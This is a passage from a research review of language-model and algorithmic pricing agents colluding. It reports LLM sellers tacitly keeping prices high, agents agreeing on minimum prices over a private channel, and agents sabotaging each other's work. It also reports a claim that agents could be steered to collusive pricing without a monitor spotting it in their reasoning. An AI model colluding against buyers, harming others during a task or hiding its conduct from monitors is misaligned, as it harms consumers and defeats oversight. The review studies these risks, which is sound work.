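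When one of two patient sellers could not see the other's past prices, prices ended 7 per cent above the competitive level. In a typical run, that seller stayed at 1.60 and did not react when its rival tried higher prices. The rival then settled at 1.55 and took more of the sales. A difference in model size affected prices much less. When the 32-billion-parameter model faced one with 14 billion, prices ended 21 per cent above the competitive level, but the sellers needed 458 rounds to get there instead of 195.

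Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion among language models is fragile and that regulators might encourage firms to use different algorithms. They also report that more competitors weaken it, with prices 36 per cent above the competitive level for three sellers, 11 per cent for four and 3 per cent for five. But all of these percentages use the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, and the demand formula gives the right benchmark for each case:

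| Patient sellers | Final price | Competitive price | Excess over competitive | Monopoly price | Share of the price gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 | 0.26 |

On this basis, three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, and five charged 15 per cent more than the competitive price. The 15 per cent figure is an underestimate, because the five-seller runs never settled and it uses the lowest of the five prices in the final round. Adding sellers seems to make monopoly pricing harder to reach, but it did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

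A check with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, further weakens the case for fragility. Two patient sellers ended at a price of 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Unequal patience lowered the price to 2.00 and unequal data lowered it to 2.09, both still above the monopoly price. Sellers also earned more when they differed. Assuming both sellers charged the average price, two patient sellers captured only about 14 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, because so many buyers had left, while the pair with unequal patience captured about 96 per cent. Each condition had only five runs, but prices varied little between them.

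### Four vendors in one market

Lee kept the instructions and data the same and varied the vendor. The sellers were the cheapest current models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting. They set prices in the four-seller market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The instructions used a shortened form of the profit wording. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 rounds, and calculated the collusion index Δ from the last 50 rounds.

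| Sellers | Δ for the market | Average price | Δ for each model's sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | Claude 0.95, Gemini 0.88 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | DeepSeek 0.87, Gemini 0.59 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | Gemini 0.52, GPT 0.17 |
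| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | DeepSeek 0.39, Claude 0.27 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | Claude 0.25, GPT −0.32 |
| 2 DeepSeek, 2 GPT | −0.11 | 1.55 | DeepSeek 0.26, GPT −0.48 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | Claude 0.16, DeepSeek 0.12, Gemini 0.09, GPT −0.29 |

The figure for four GPT sellers is negative because their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 of the 20 runs and buyers left, not because the sellers competed. The models' plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Something similar happened to the two booksellers. The drift also affected other models. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers settled on stable prices, compared with 102 of 120 without them.

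Gemini's influence came mainly from its opening price. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude sellers mostly stopped reacting to undercuts. Both cut their prices after about half of new undercuts in the early rounds, but after only about a fifth later on. Markets that included Gemini therefore tended to settle at higher prices. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the sellers settled at their opening price of 3.00. Each earned less than half the competitive profit at that price, and in their notes they called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

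When two models share a market, the one that charges less usually earns more. Under this demand formula, a seller that charges 0.06 less than another sells about 27 per cent more. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's price averaged 1.85 and DeepSeek's 1.79, and the DeepSeek sellers captured much more of the available profit. The gap lasted because the Gemini sellers rarely responded to it. Economists have long described the same pattern among human firms, where a price leader keeps the price up and its followers take the sales. GPT is an exception, since it earned less than every partner without leading prices upward. Lee attributes this to GPT's tendency to price too high just after a partner had cut its price and too low just after a partner had raised it.

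Lee agrees with Keppo and colleagues that results from identical sellers are a poor guide to mixed markets, but their policy conclusions differ. Keppo and colleagues recommend diversity as a protection against collusion. In Lee's data, however, mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones (averages of 0.31 and 0.40), and the most profitable market combined models from two vendors.

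Much of this disagreement comes from what each study varied. Unequal goals or data change what a seller is trying to do or what it can see, while a different vendor changes neither. In the work of Keppo and colleagues, the nearest equivalent to a different vendor is a difference in model size, which also hardly lowered prices. The studies also define a settled market differently. Sellers whose prices drift together can pass the 5 per cent test, but they fail Lee's test, which allows price changes in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

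The ranking of vendors deserves little weight because Lee used one prompt and the cheapest models, and expects the ranking to change as vendors release new ones. In the main test, none of the seven effects of mixing models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though a second test supported the fall in the market with one of each model. The estimated effect of mixing Gemini with GPT changed sign between two batches of runs collected a day apart. There is stronger evidence that the cheaper models in a pair earn more, and this gap appeared in all six pairings.

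### The same model with different inputs

Even the choice of model and instructions does not determine the result. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) changed how the model received information and how it set prices. Their main market is more competitive than the others. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost them 0.10, buyers pay up to 0.36, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. Competition should push prices down to 0.126 or lower, and most conventional learning programs the researchers tried eventually reached that range.

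In one setup, two sellers running Google's Gemini 3 Flash each chose a price every round and saw the full record of the other's prices. They kept prices so high that buyers received only 15 per cent of the total gain from trade. In another setup, each seller saw only a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, issued a set of probabilities from which the system drew its prices. Buyers then received 95 per cent of the gain.

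To find out which change mattered, the researchers altered one feature at a time in the market Fish and colleagues had used, with five runs for each change. Prices stayed near the monopoly level when the model issued probabilities instead of a single price. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the full record with a summary roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. With all the changes together, prices rose only 13 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Keppo and colleagues likewise found that the presence of a seller without price data weakens high prices.

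The outcome is less clear when only one seller lacks the data. Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that saw the full record with one that saw summaries. When both could see the rival's price, the seller with the full record kept its price at 0.36 for the last 100 rounds. The other matched that price two-thirds of the time and undercut it by one step the rest of the time, which earned it 66 per cent of the profit. When the second seller could not see its rival's price, its share of the profit rose to 71 per cent. The market price averaged about 0.26, still far above the competitive level, and the second seller could tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

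These mixed results come from single runs, so they show what can happen but not how often. They also suggest that it is hard to predict which seller will gain. In one pairing of Gemini sellers, the one with summaries earned 86 per cent of the profit. When the researchers repeated that pairing with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, and switched on reasoning, the seller with the full record earned 96 per cent of it.

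### Who raised the price, and who earned from it

A seller in these markets controls its own model, instructions and data, but not the combination of models that determines the price. In Lee's experiment, two sellers using Claude were part of a near-monopoly when the other two sellers used Gemini, but profits were roughly competitive when the other two used GPT. Inspecting the Claude sellers' instructions and software would reveal no difference between the two cases. Sellers may not know which models their competitors use, and a vendor can update a model without any decision by the sellers.

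This makes it hard to say what a careful seller should have done. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether using it would lead to collusion with other sellers, and gets a firm no. Several merchants could do this in good faith and still end up with prices well above the competitive level. ChatGPT's answer does not excuse them from checking what happens afterwards. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". A seller can at least compare its prices with its costs and test its model against several kinds of rival before using it. Testing the model only against copies of itself would not be enough, because DeepSeek sellers captured 24 per cent of the profit gap among themselves and 87 per cent alongside Gemini.

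An authority that found a market like that one would have difficulty deciding which firm to hold liable. The Gemini sellers kept the price up but earned less from it than the DeepSeek sellers, who gained most by charging less than their rivals, which competition law normally encourages. Lee concludes that the firm that led the price is the one that gained least, so an authority that pursued the biggest winner would be pursuing a follower.

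The problem is smaller if the aim is compensation rather than blame. If every seller had to hand over its profit above the competitive level, nobody would need to identify a leader. The Gemini sellers gained less than the DeepSeek sellers but still captured 59 per cent of the gap, so they would provide about 40 per cent of the money and the DeepSeek sellers 60 per cent. But this remedy fails when prices rise so high that sellers have no excess profit to hand over. The four GPT sellers charged an average of 2.62 and earned less than they would have under competition, although their customers were on average slightly worse off than under a monopoly.

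The vendor is another candidate for accountability. Google could have found that its model opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases by running the same test. But that result comes from one set of instructions in one artificial market, and the vendor does not see the instructions a later customer will write or the rivals that customer will face. It would be more reasonable to expect a company that sells a finished pricing product to test it in mixed markets, since it chooses the instructions and the data as well as the model.

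Rules for individual sellers could have lowered some of these prices. The undercutting wording lowered prices but still left them 15 per cent too high. Hiding rivals' past prices from both sellers also left prices roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Results varied when only one seller was unable to see its rival's prices. Prices fell sharply in the experiment of Keppo and colleagues, but in the single run of Bichler and colleagues the market price was still about 60 per cent of the way from cost to the monopoly price. A market operator could apply such a limit to every seller, and Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms give pricing programs delayed or summarised data. On a public website, though, a seller can collect its rivals' prices from the page.

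## Forbidding collusion in the instructions, or enforcing a rule on the market

The simplest safeguard for a seller that uses a language model is to forbid collusion in the model's instructions. A market operator can also monitor the market and fine sellers when their joint result looks collusive. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared these approaches and found that fines had a large effect, but a written ban had no reliable effect. Other researchers have found that a written ban can be very effective, in one case with the same model.

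### A market that two firms can divide

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a market from earlier work by Lin and colleagues. Two firms each make two products, A and B, and decide how many units of each to make. They don't set prices. The price of each product depends on the total output of both firms:

price = 100 − (total output)/2

Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs. Each can make at most 100 units a round.

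The competitive benchmark is again the point at which neither firm gains by changing its own decision in a single round. Firm 1's best output of A is 60 minus half of Firm 2's, and Firm 2's best output of A is 50 minus half of Firm 1's. Solving the two equations gives 46.7 units for Firm 1 and 26.7 for Firm 2, and the quantities are reversed for product B. Both products sell for 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444 a round.

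The firms can do better by dividing the market. If each makes 60 units of its cheap product and none of the other, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Firm 2 could earn another 200 in a single round by making 20 units of A, but it would lose 356 a round if Firm 1 went back to competing in response. As with high prices, patient firms can keep the market divided without communicating.

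The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) using two measures. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm splits its output between the products. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared shares of a product's output, which is 0.5 when two firms split a product equally and 1 when one firm makes all of it. The grade depends only on how far each measure exceeds its competitive benchmark, where a firm puts 64 per cent of its output into its cheap product. A run is severe if either firm puts more than about 84 per cent into one product, or somewhat less if concentration is also high.

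### A rulebook, a detector and an enforcer

In the condition with no rule, the researchers instructed each model only to maximise its firm's long-run profit. For the written ban, they added a notice prohibiting coordinating output with competitors, holding back output to raise prices, and specialising in some products while leaving others to a competitor. The notice also mentioned possible monitoring, but a firm that ignored the ban faced no consequences.

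In the enforcement condition, a public rulebook listed every status a firm could have, every permitted change of status and the penalty attached to each. A detector, which was ordinary code with fixed thresholds, checked the public output record every round for four signs: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' quantities staying unusually close for several rounds, high concentration and high specialisation. When these signs crossed the thresholds, the detector opened a case.

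A separate program, the enforcer, then moved the firm one step along the path in the rulebook, which ran from good standing to a warning, then a fine, then a temporary suspension from the market. Fines started at 35 per cent of the round's profit and rose to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200. Two rounds of improved behaviour earned a credit that reduced the fine. The enforcer recorded every step in a permanent log. Each round, the firms' prompts included a notice with both firms' status and advice to diversify.

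According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, collusion is not profitable if the probability of a penalty times its size is at least the gain from colluding. Here the gain is at most 356 a round. The lowest fine would take 630 from a firm earning 1,800, so it would deter a purely self-interested firm if it were imposed in at least 56 per cent of rounds. A fine of all the round's profit would need to be imposed in only 20 per cent of rounds.

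### The effect on market division

The researchers tested three models in all six possible pairings, with 15 runs per pairing in each condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

| Firms | Average grade, no rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| 2 GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| 2 Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
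| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of severe runs | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average grade in all six pairings. If it had no effect, all six averages would move in the same direction only about 3 per cent of the time. The written ban lowered the average grade in four pairings and raised it in two. The larger increase was in the pairing of two GPT-5 Mini firms, but grades varied by about one point from run to run, so with 15 runs in each condition even this increase could be due to chance.

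Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that "declarative prohibitions do not bind under optimisation pressure", and that safety work should focus more on the market's rules than on individual agents. Their experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. The limit on specialisation is a rule about each firm's conduct, since an inspector can check it by looking at that firm's output alone. The written ban also included this limit in looser words, so the main difference was enforcement.

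### Divided markets with low prices

The grades measure how firms divide production, so a high grade in this market does not always mean high prices. In the runs by Lin and colleagues, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm makes 80 units of the product it can make more cheaply, the run is graded severe, because 94 per cent of each firm's output is in one product. But total output of each product is then 85 units and the price is 57.50, well below the competitive 63.33. Each firm earns 1,437.50, slightly less than under competition. Buyers are better off, partly because production costs are lower when each firm mostly makes its cheaper product. The harmful division, in which each firm makes 60 units and the price is 70, gets the same grade.

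The published profits don't show which kind of division the experiment produced. With no rule, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 over a whole run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report this as a "profit excess" of 26.63, but that figure compares profit from the whole run with the competitive profit from a single round (2,889). The total equals 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. The models' prompts had room for 30 rounds of history, and if the runs lasted at least that long, the firms earned less than they would have by competing. So the experiment is good evidence that enforcement can break up a division of the market, but weak evidence that buyers gained from it.

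### False alarms and what an enforcer must observe

The detector needs data on how much of each product every firm makes. To set sensible thresholds, its designers also need a competitive benchmark, which depends on costs and demand. The operator of an online marketplace can see its sellers' sales but usually has to guess their costs.

It is hard to tell how often the enforcer punished firms that were competing. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In 43 runs the final grade was only mild, and in at least 34 of those the enforcer had sanctioned a firm. Early sanctions may have corrected these firms, since the first took effect around round 5 on average, or the detector may have flagged firms that were never colluding. The researchers chose thresholds meant to keep false alarms low, but measuring the false-alarm rate would require running the detector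 on firms known to compete. Some of its warning signs would be common among such firms, because competing firms expand together when demand rises and produce identical quantities when their costs are identical.

The grades are based on two of the four signs the detector uses. A firm that learned to spread its output just enough to avoid a fine would therefore also get a good grade, whatever happened to prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

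*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) raises a more basic problem. Collusion depends on how agents would react to each other, but an enforcer normally sees only what they did. Prices move together even among firms that only maximise current profit. The paper proposes copying a running market, forcing one agent to behave differently for one round in one copy, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two copies. Both copies use the same random numbers, so nearly all of the difference must come from the forced change. This resembles the forced price cut in the Q-learning experiments, with a better control. But an enforcer would need to run every seller's model, which requires far more access than a public record of prices or output provides.

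### Fines without warnings, and warnings without fines

In the two-product market, sanctioned firms lost money but also received advice and a status report every round, and these messages alone might have changed their behaviour. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested financial penalties and messages separately in the pricing market used by Fish and colleagues. Both sellers used DeepSeek-V3.1, and each condition had seven runs. The table shows results for the profit wording, which had produced high prices in the earlier work. Its collusion index is the price-based version.

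| Condition | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Written warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Unannounced damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

The warning mentioned an antitrust regulator and said that "sustained supra-competitive pricing patterns may trigger intervention or penalties". The index fell by more than half even though no penalty existed.

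In the damages condition, the sellers received no warning. Instead, the system reduced the profit each seller saw:

reported profit = actual profit − φ × X

X is the seller's accumulated overcharge. Each round, it equals 90 per cent of its previous value plus 15 per cent of the new overcharge, which is the number of units sold times the amount by which the price exceeds the competitive price. φ is the chance of detection. It starts at 2 per cent, grows when the average price over 25 rounds is more than a fifth of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and rises temporarily after a price increase.

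Suppose both sellers hold their prices at 1.80. X settles at 1.5 times one round's overcharge, and φ settles at 0.44. The deduction then takes 27 per cent of profit and leaves each seller 0.239 a round, slightly more than the 0.223 it would earn by competing. At the monopoly price, the deduction takes nearly half, leaving 0.174. Under this formula, the most profitable joint price is about 1.65, which leaves each seller 0.269. Two sellers that understood the formula could therefore have kept overcharging.

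On average they went lower than that. Garra searched their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. This suggests that sanctions can work even when agents aren't told about them, though a real regulator would have to announce its fines and so would combine sanctions with information. It also suggests that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were too pessimistic about words alone. Garra's ranking of damages above warnings is tentative because it rests on a single model and seven runs per condition.

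### Instructions that worked too well

A ban had a much larger effect in an experiment by Keppo and colleagues. They prompted sellers using GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how. This instruction cut the average price of two patient sellers from 2.31 to 1.04, which is 29 per cent below the competitive price and barely above the unit cost of 1.

At a price of 1.04, each seller would earn about 0.02 a round, a tenth of what it would earn by competing, so it would have a strong reason to delete the instruction. When one seller could not see its rival's past prices, the same instruction produced a price of 1.44, only 2 per cent below the competitive level, so its effect depends on what else the sellers know. Keppo and colleagues add that firms may not want to use such instructions and that regulators may be unable to check whether they do.

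In the two-product market, by contrast, GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more often with a ban than without one. This may be partly because a seller that sets prices can obey in an obvious way, by cutting its price. The ban in the two-product market combined several prohibitions with a reminder to maximise the firm's own profit, and these can conflict. If a firm responds to the ban on holding back output by making more of its cheap product, it becomes more specialised, and its grade can get worse even though buyers pay less. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for the same model's opposite results.

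A ban can also fail when sellers set prices. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), sellers using DeepSeek-R1 in a similar pricing market tended towards tacit collusion even when instructed not to collude. Modifying these agents so that they would stop took considerable effort. The success with GPT-5-mini may therefore not carry over to other models.

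Given these results, a written ban on collusion is poor evidence that a firm has taken enough care. A firm can sincerely forbid collusion and still charge collusive prices, and a less sincere firm can write the same ban to protect itself. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* therefore argues that firms should have to show, through behavioural tests, that their agents do not undermine competition. It also reports that researchers could steer the agents towards either high or competitive prices without another language model detecting the difference in the agents' written reasoning. If so, reading an agent's explanations would not replace testing its behaviour.

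### Agents that can talk to each other

Sellers in these experiments could not exchange messages, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which they sometimes could. Three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In round 1, an agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which sellers would cover which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

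An investigator who found those messages would have the kind of evidence missing in tacit collusion, though a court would still have to decide whether an agreement between programs counts as one between their owners. The owners could reduce the risk by blocking private channels between competing agents. But when Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but doesn't report how high the prices were. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion by themselves, because identical sellers in a competitive market also charge the same price.

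Anthropic also found harmful joint results unrelated to prices. In one experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Each agent had a reason to ask often because the others were doing so. A cap on requests per agent would probably have prevented most of the congestion, and the system's operator could impose one without knowing the agents' goals.

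In another experiment, three agents had incompatible tasks on the same computer system, and none knew at first that the others existed. They tended to assume the others were obstructing them on purpose, and responded by sabotaging each other's work. Some models usually locked the others out or never settled the conflict, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs. Better judgment in each model would help, but so would having the person who assigns the tasks check first that they are compatible, and that person is also the easiest to hold responsible.

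Anthropic concludes that making models more intelligent or aligning each one individually does not automatically produce good coordination. For overloaded systems, it suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on good practice. But a similar channel let the pricing agents agree on minimum prices, so an operator has to decide which subjects agents may coordinate on.

### Borrowing from cartel law

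Useful cooperation and harmful collusion can look alike, which *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls the boundary problem. The paper sorts the tools used against human cartels into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and proposes a version of each for AI agents. The public rulebook of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues combines sanctions with monitoring.

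Market design may be easier to transfer than the other tools because it does not require proof that anyone colluded. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding plans for future prices. The equivalent for pricing agents would be the delayed or summarised data that Bichler and colleagues suggested. They also cite the French mobile market, where three operators had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012 and forced them to respond. Garra tried something similar by adding a third seller that chose random prices close to the original competitive level. The two language models' average price fell to 1.33, below the new competitive level of 1.39, but this approach requires somebody to supply and pay for the extra seller.

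Leniency is harder to adapt. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the scheme. An agent that has learned to charge a high price has no scheme to reveal. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee to reward a price cut instead of a confession. The operator guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if rivals then cut theirs in retaliation. If the threat of retaliation is what keeps prices high, every seller has a reason to cut first, and the operator may never have to pay. The language models tested by Fish and colleagues barely retaliated, so there was little threat for the guarantee to remove. Mentioning the guarantee in the instructions might still help, because the prospect of a price war had raised those models' prices slightly.

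Sanctions also need a stable target. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can alter a penalised model slightly and release it under a new name with a clean record. Fining the firm instead of excluding the model largely avoids this problem, since the firm's accounts don't reset when it changes software. The regulator must then decide how much each firm should pay. In one run of the two-product experiment, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028.20 in fines by round 25 and was losing all its profit, while its only competitor was in good standing. That could be fair if the competitor had started making both products. When several sellers charge the same high price, though, they don't differ in this way. Garra's formula can still divide the fine by charging each seller for its own overcharge, but a regulator would first have to know the competitive price.

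## Pricing software at German petrol stations

At a real petrol station, an outsider can see the posted price but not the software, the sales or the price that competition would have produced. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found that German stations' margins (the pump price minus the wholesale price per litre) rose where competing stations appeared to have adopted pricing software.

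Germany is a good place to study pricing software because petrol stations must report every price change in real time to a unit of the federal cartel office, which passes the prices to apps and navigation services so that drivers can find cheap petrol. *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, reports an average of 22 price changes a day. The government introduced the system in 2013, partly out of concern about tacit collusion, but it also gives pricing programs a continuous record of their rivals' prices. Assad and colleagues used records from 2016 to 2018 for stations across the country.

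### Working out who had the software

According to trade publications, pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it. The economists therefore looked for sudden changes in how each station priced. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by two of the economists, Clark and Ershov, describes the four measures used in the final version of the study: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, and the responses to changes in crude oil prices and local weather. For each measure at each station, the economists tested every possible week as a dividing line and calculated how much better two patterns, one before that week and one after, fitted the data than a single pattern. The week with the best fit was the most likely date of a change.

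A new manager or a new rival could change any one of these measures. A station therefore counted as an adopter only if at least two measures had their most likely break within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test. Some probably met it by chance, but chance matches would be spread over the whole period, and most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017.

Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect margins. A station with a capable manager, or in a district that is getting richer, might buy software and also earn more for unrelated reasons. The economists therefore wanted to use the decision of the brand's headquarters, which can subsidise software or train staff to use it. They could not observe that decision either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy. This proxy, known as an instrumental variable,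 let them estimate the effect from adoption driven by the brand rather than by local conditions. The method works only if headquarters did nothing else at the same time that raised margins.

### Margins rose only where every rival adopted

| Comparison | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Adopting stations, on average | up about 15% |
| Adopting stations with no local rival | no detectable rise |
| Markets of two or three stations, only some adopt | no detectable rise |
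| Markets of two or three stations, all adopt | up almost 40% |

The pattern is more certain than the exact percentages. The figures of 15 and almost 40 per cent come from Clark and Ershov's summary of the version the journal accepted, but MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the notice of a later talk by Ershov, gives 30 per cent for the last row. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three measures instead of four, classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9 per cent, or 0.8 cents a litre. This implies an average margin of about 9 cents a litre, so a rise of 30 to 40 per cent would add between €1.30 and €1.80 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank.

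Margins did not rise at stations with no local rival, and in the draft their highest prices even fell. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand or wholesale costs better, it should have raised them at these stations too. So the software seems to have changed how stations competed. The comparison also makes it less likely that margins rose because headquarters decided to charge more everywhere, since that would have raised them at isolated stations as well. It does not rule out that a brand bought the software and decided in the same months to compete less with nearby rivals.

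Blame is hard to assign because margins in a two-station market rise only when both stations buy the software. The second purchase triggers the rise, but the second station did only what the first had already done. An inspector who examined the first station's effect on prices while its rival still set prices by hand would have found no harm.

### Matching, punishing or something else

Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately in response to a rival's cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In the draft, the more expensive of two stations also undercut the cheaper one less often.

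Quick matching can keep prices high by removing the reward for a price cut. Suppose two stations each sell 300 litres an hour at a margin of 9 cents a litre, earning €27 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent and takes 100 litres an hour from the other. It earns €32 an hour until the rival matches the cut, then €24 an hour until prices recover. If the rival takes four hours to match and prices recover four hours after that, the station gains €20 and then loses €12. If the rival instead matches within five minutes, the station gains at most 42 cents before losing the same €12.

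A program can have this effect without any rule for punishing rivals. It may match the lowest price nearby, which drivers would normally welcome. Shell had started its own price-matching policy in 2015. Clark and Ershov say only that the behaviour is "somewhat analogous" to punishment or price matching. Price data alone cannot show whether the programs are punishing rivals or matching their prices, or whether they resemble the simulated programs that seemed to punish price cuts.

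In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. The economists thought the programs spent that year learning not to undercut each other. Better forecasts or faster price matching should have had an effect sooner. But even at 22 price changes a day, a station makes only about 8,000 in a year, and the simulated Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Training on past data, which vendors say they do first, could account for the difference. Staff at the brands or vendors may also have spent the year adjusting the settings, in which case people did some of the learning.

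The study also cannot show whether neighbouring stations used the same vendor. Harrington (2024) writes that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. The margins would look the same whether or not rivals shared a supplier. Rivals that did might have been following one pricing method or even drawing on each other's data, while those with different suppliers could have reached high prices only by reacting to each other.

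The results also don't show how close prices came to the monopoly level, because the German records contain only prices. Assad and colleagues compared markets where all stations adopted the software with markets where none did, and stations in the markets without it may already have been charging more than the competitive price.

### Faster sellers and shared suppliers

In online retail, differences in how quickly sellers update their prices may be enough to raise prices. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay found that when some sellers' programs reprice faster than others', all the sellers' prices rise.

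The two-seller market from the Q-learning experiments shows how a difference in speed can raise prices. Suppose one seller changes its price rarely, while the other reacts at once with whatever price earns it most. The slow seller knows that a high price will draw a high price in reply. Under the market's demand formula, its best price is about 1.64 and the fast seller's best response is about 1.55. Both are above the competitive price of 1.47, though neither seller has threatened the other. The slow seller earns 0.237 a round instead of 0.223, and the fast one earns 0.295. But this effect should appear as soon as one seller speeds up, and German margins did not rise where only some stations adopted the software, so speed alone is unlikely to explain the German result.

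In 2022, the economist Leon Musolff found price cycles on Amazon. Sellers' programs undercut each other until one raised its price back to a high level and the others followed. Lee describes the patterns as consistent with tacit collusion. A seller who writes a rule for such increases has at least made a choice that an investigator could find.

A newer field study, *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026), comes closer to answering the question about vendors. It covers large batteries in Australia's electricity market, which charge when power is cheap and sell when it is expensive. Their owners leave the bidding to software, and two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known. A central mechanism turns all bids into a price, so Eschenbaum could change one battery's bid, recalculate the market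 outcome and see who would have gained or lost.

Eschenbaum looked for moments when a battery held back power that its owner could have sold at a profit, even after allowing for the value of saving the charge. In the evening peak, batteries did this when selling would have lowered the profits of rival-owned batteries that used the same software. They bid as though a dollar of those rivals' profit was worth about as much as a dollar of their own. As a check, Eschenbaum replaced the rivals with 500 similar groups of batteries that used other suppliers, and none explained the bids as well.

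The effect appeared only where one supplier ran more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity with bids near the market price. It cost consumers about $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids would have stayed the same. An authority that measured concentration by ownership would have missed it, because the batteries belonged to separate firms. The evidence comes from bids, not code, so it doesn't show whether a supplier designed its software to protect its other customers. If one did, the result was not emergent, and that supplier would be the obvious party to hold responsible.

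### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon designed a program to get rivals to raise their prices. According to the FTC, the program, code-named Project Nessie, identified products for which other online shops were likely to follow an Amazon price increase, raised Amazon's prices for those products, and kept them high once the other shops had followed. David Shepardson of Reuters reported the agency's claim that US households paid more than $1 billion extra as a result. Amazon has said that the project was meant to stop its price matching from producing unsustainably low prices, and that it abandoned the project years ago.

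The high prices here also depended on rivals' reactions, but according to the FTC, Amazon predicted those reactions and built the program around them. If so, the high prices were an intended result of one firm's conduct. A rule for single firms could forbid such a program, and investigators could look for evidence in Amazon's code and records. The FTC does not need to prove an agreement between firms, because the law it enforces also covers unfair methods of competition by one firm.

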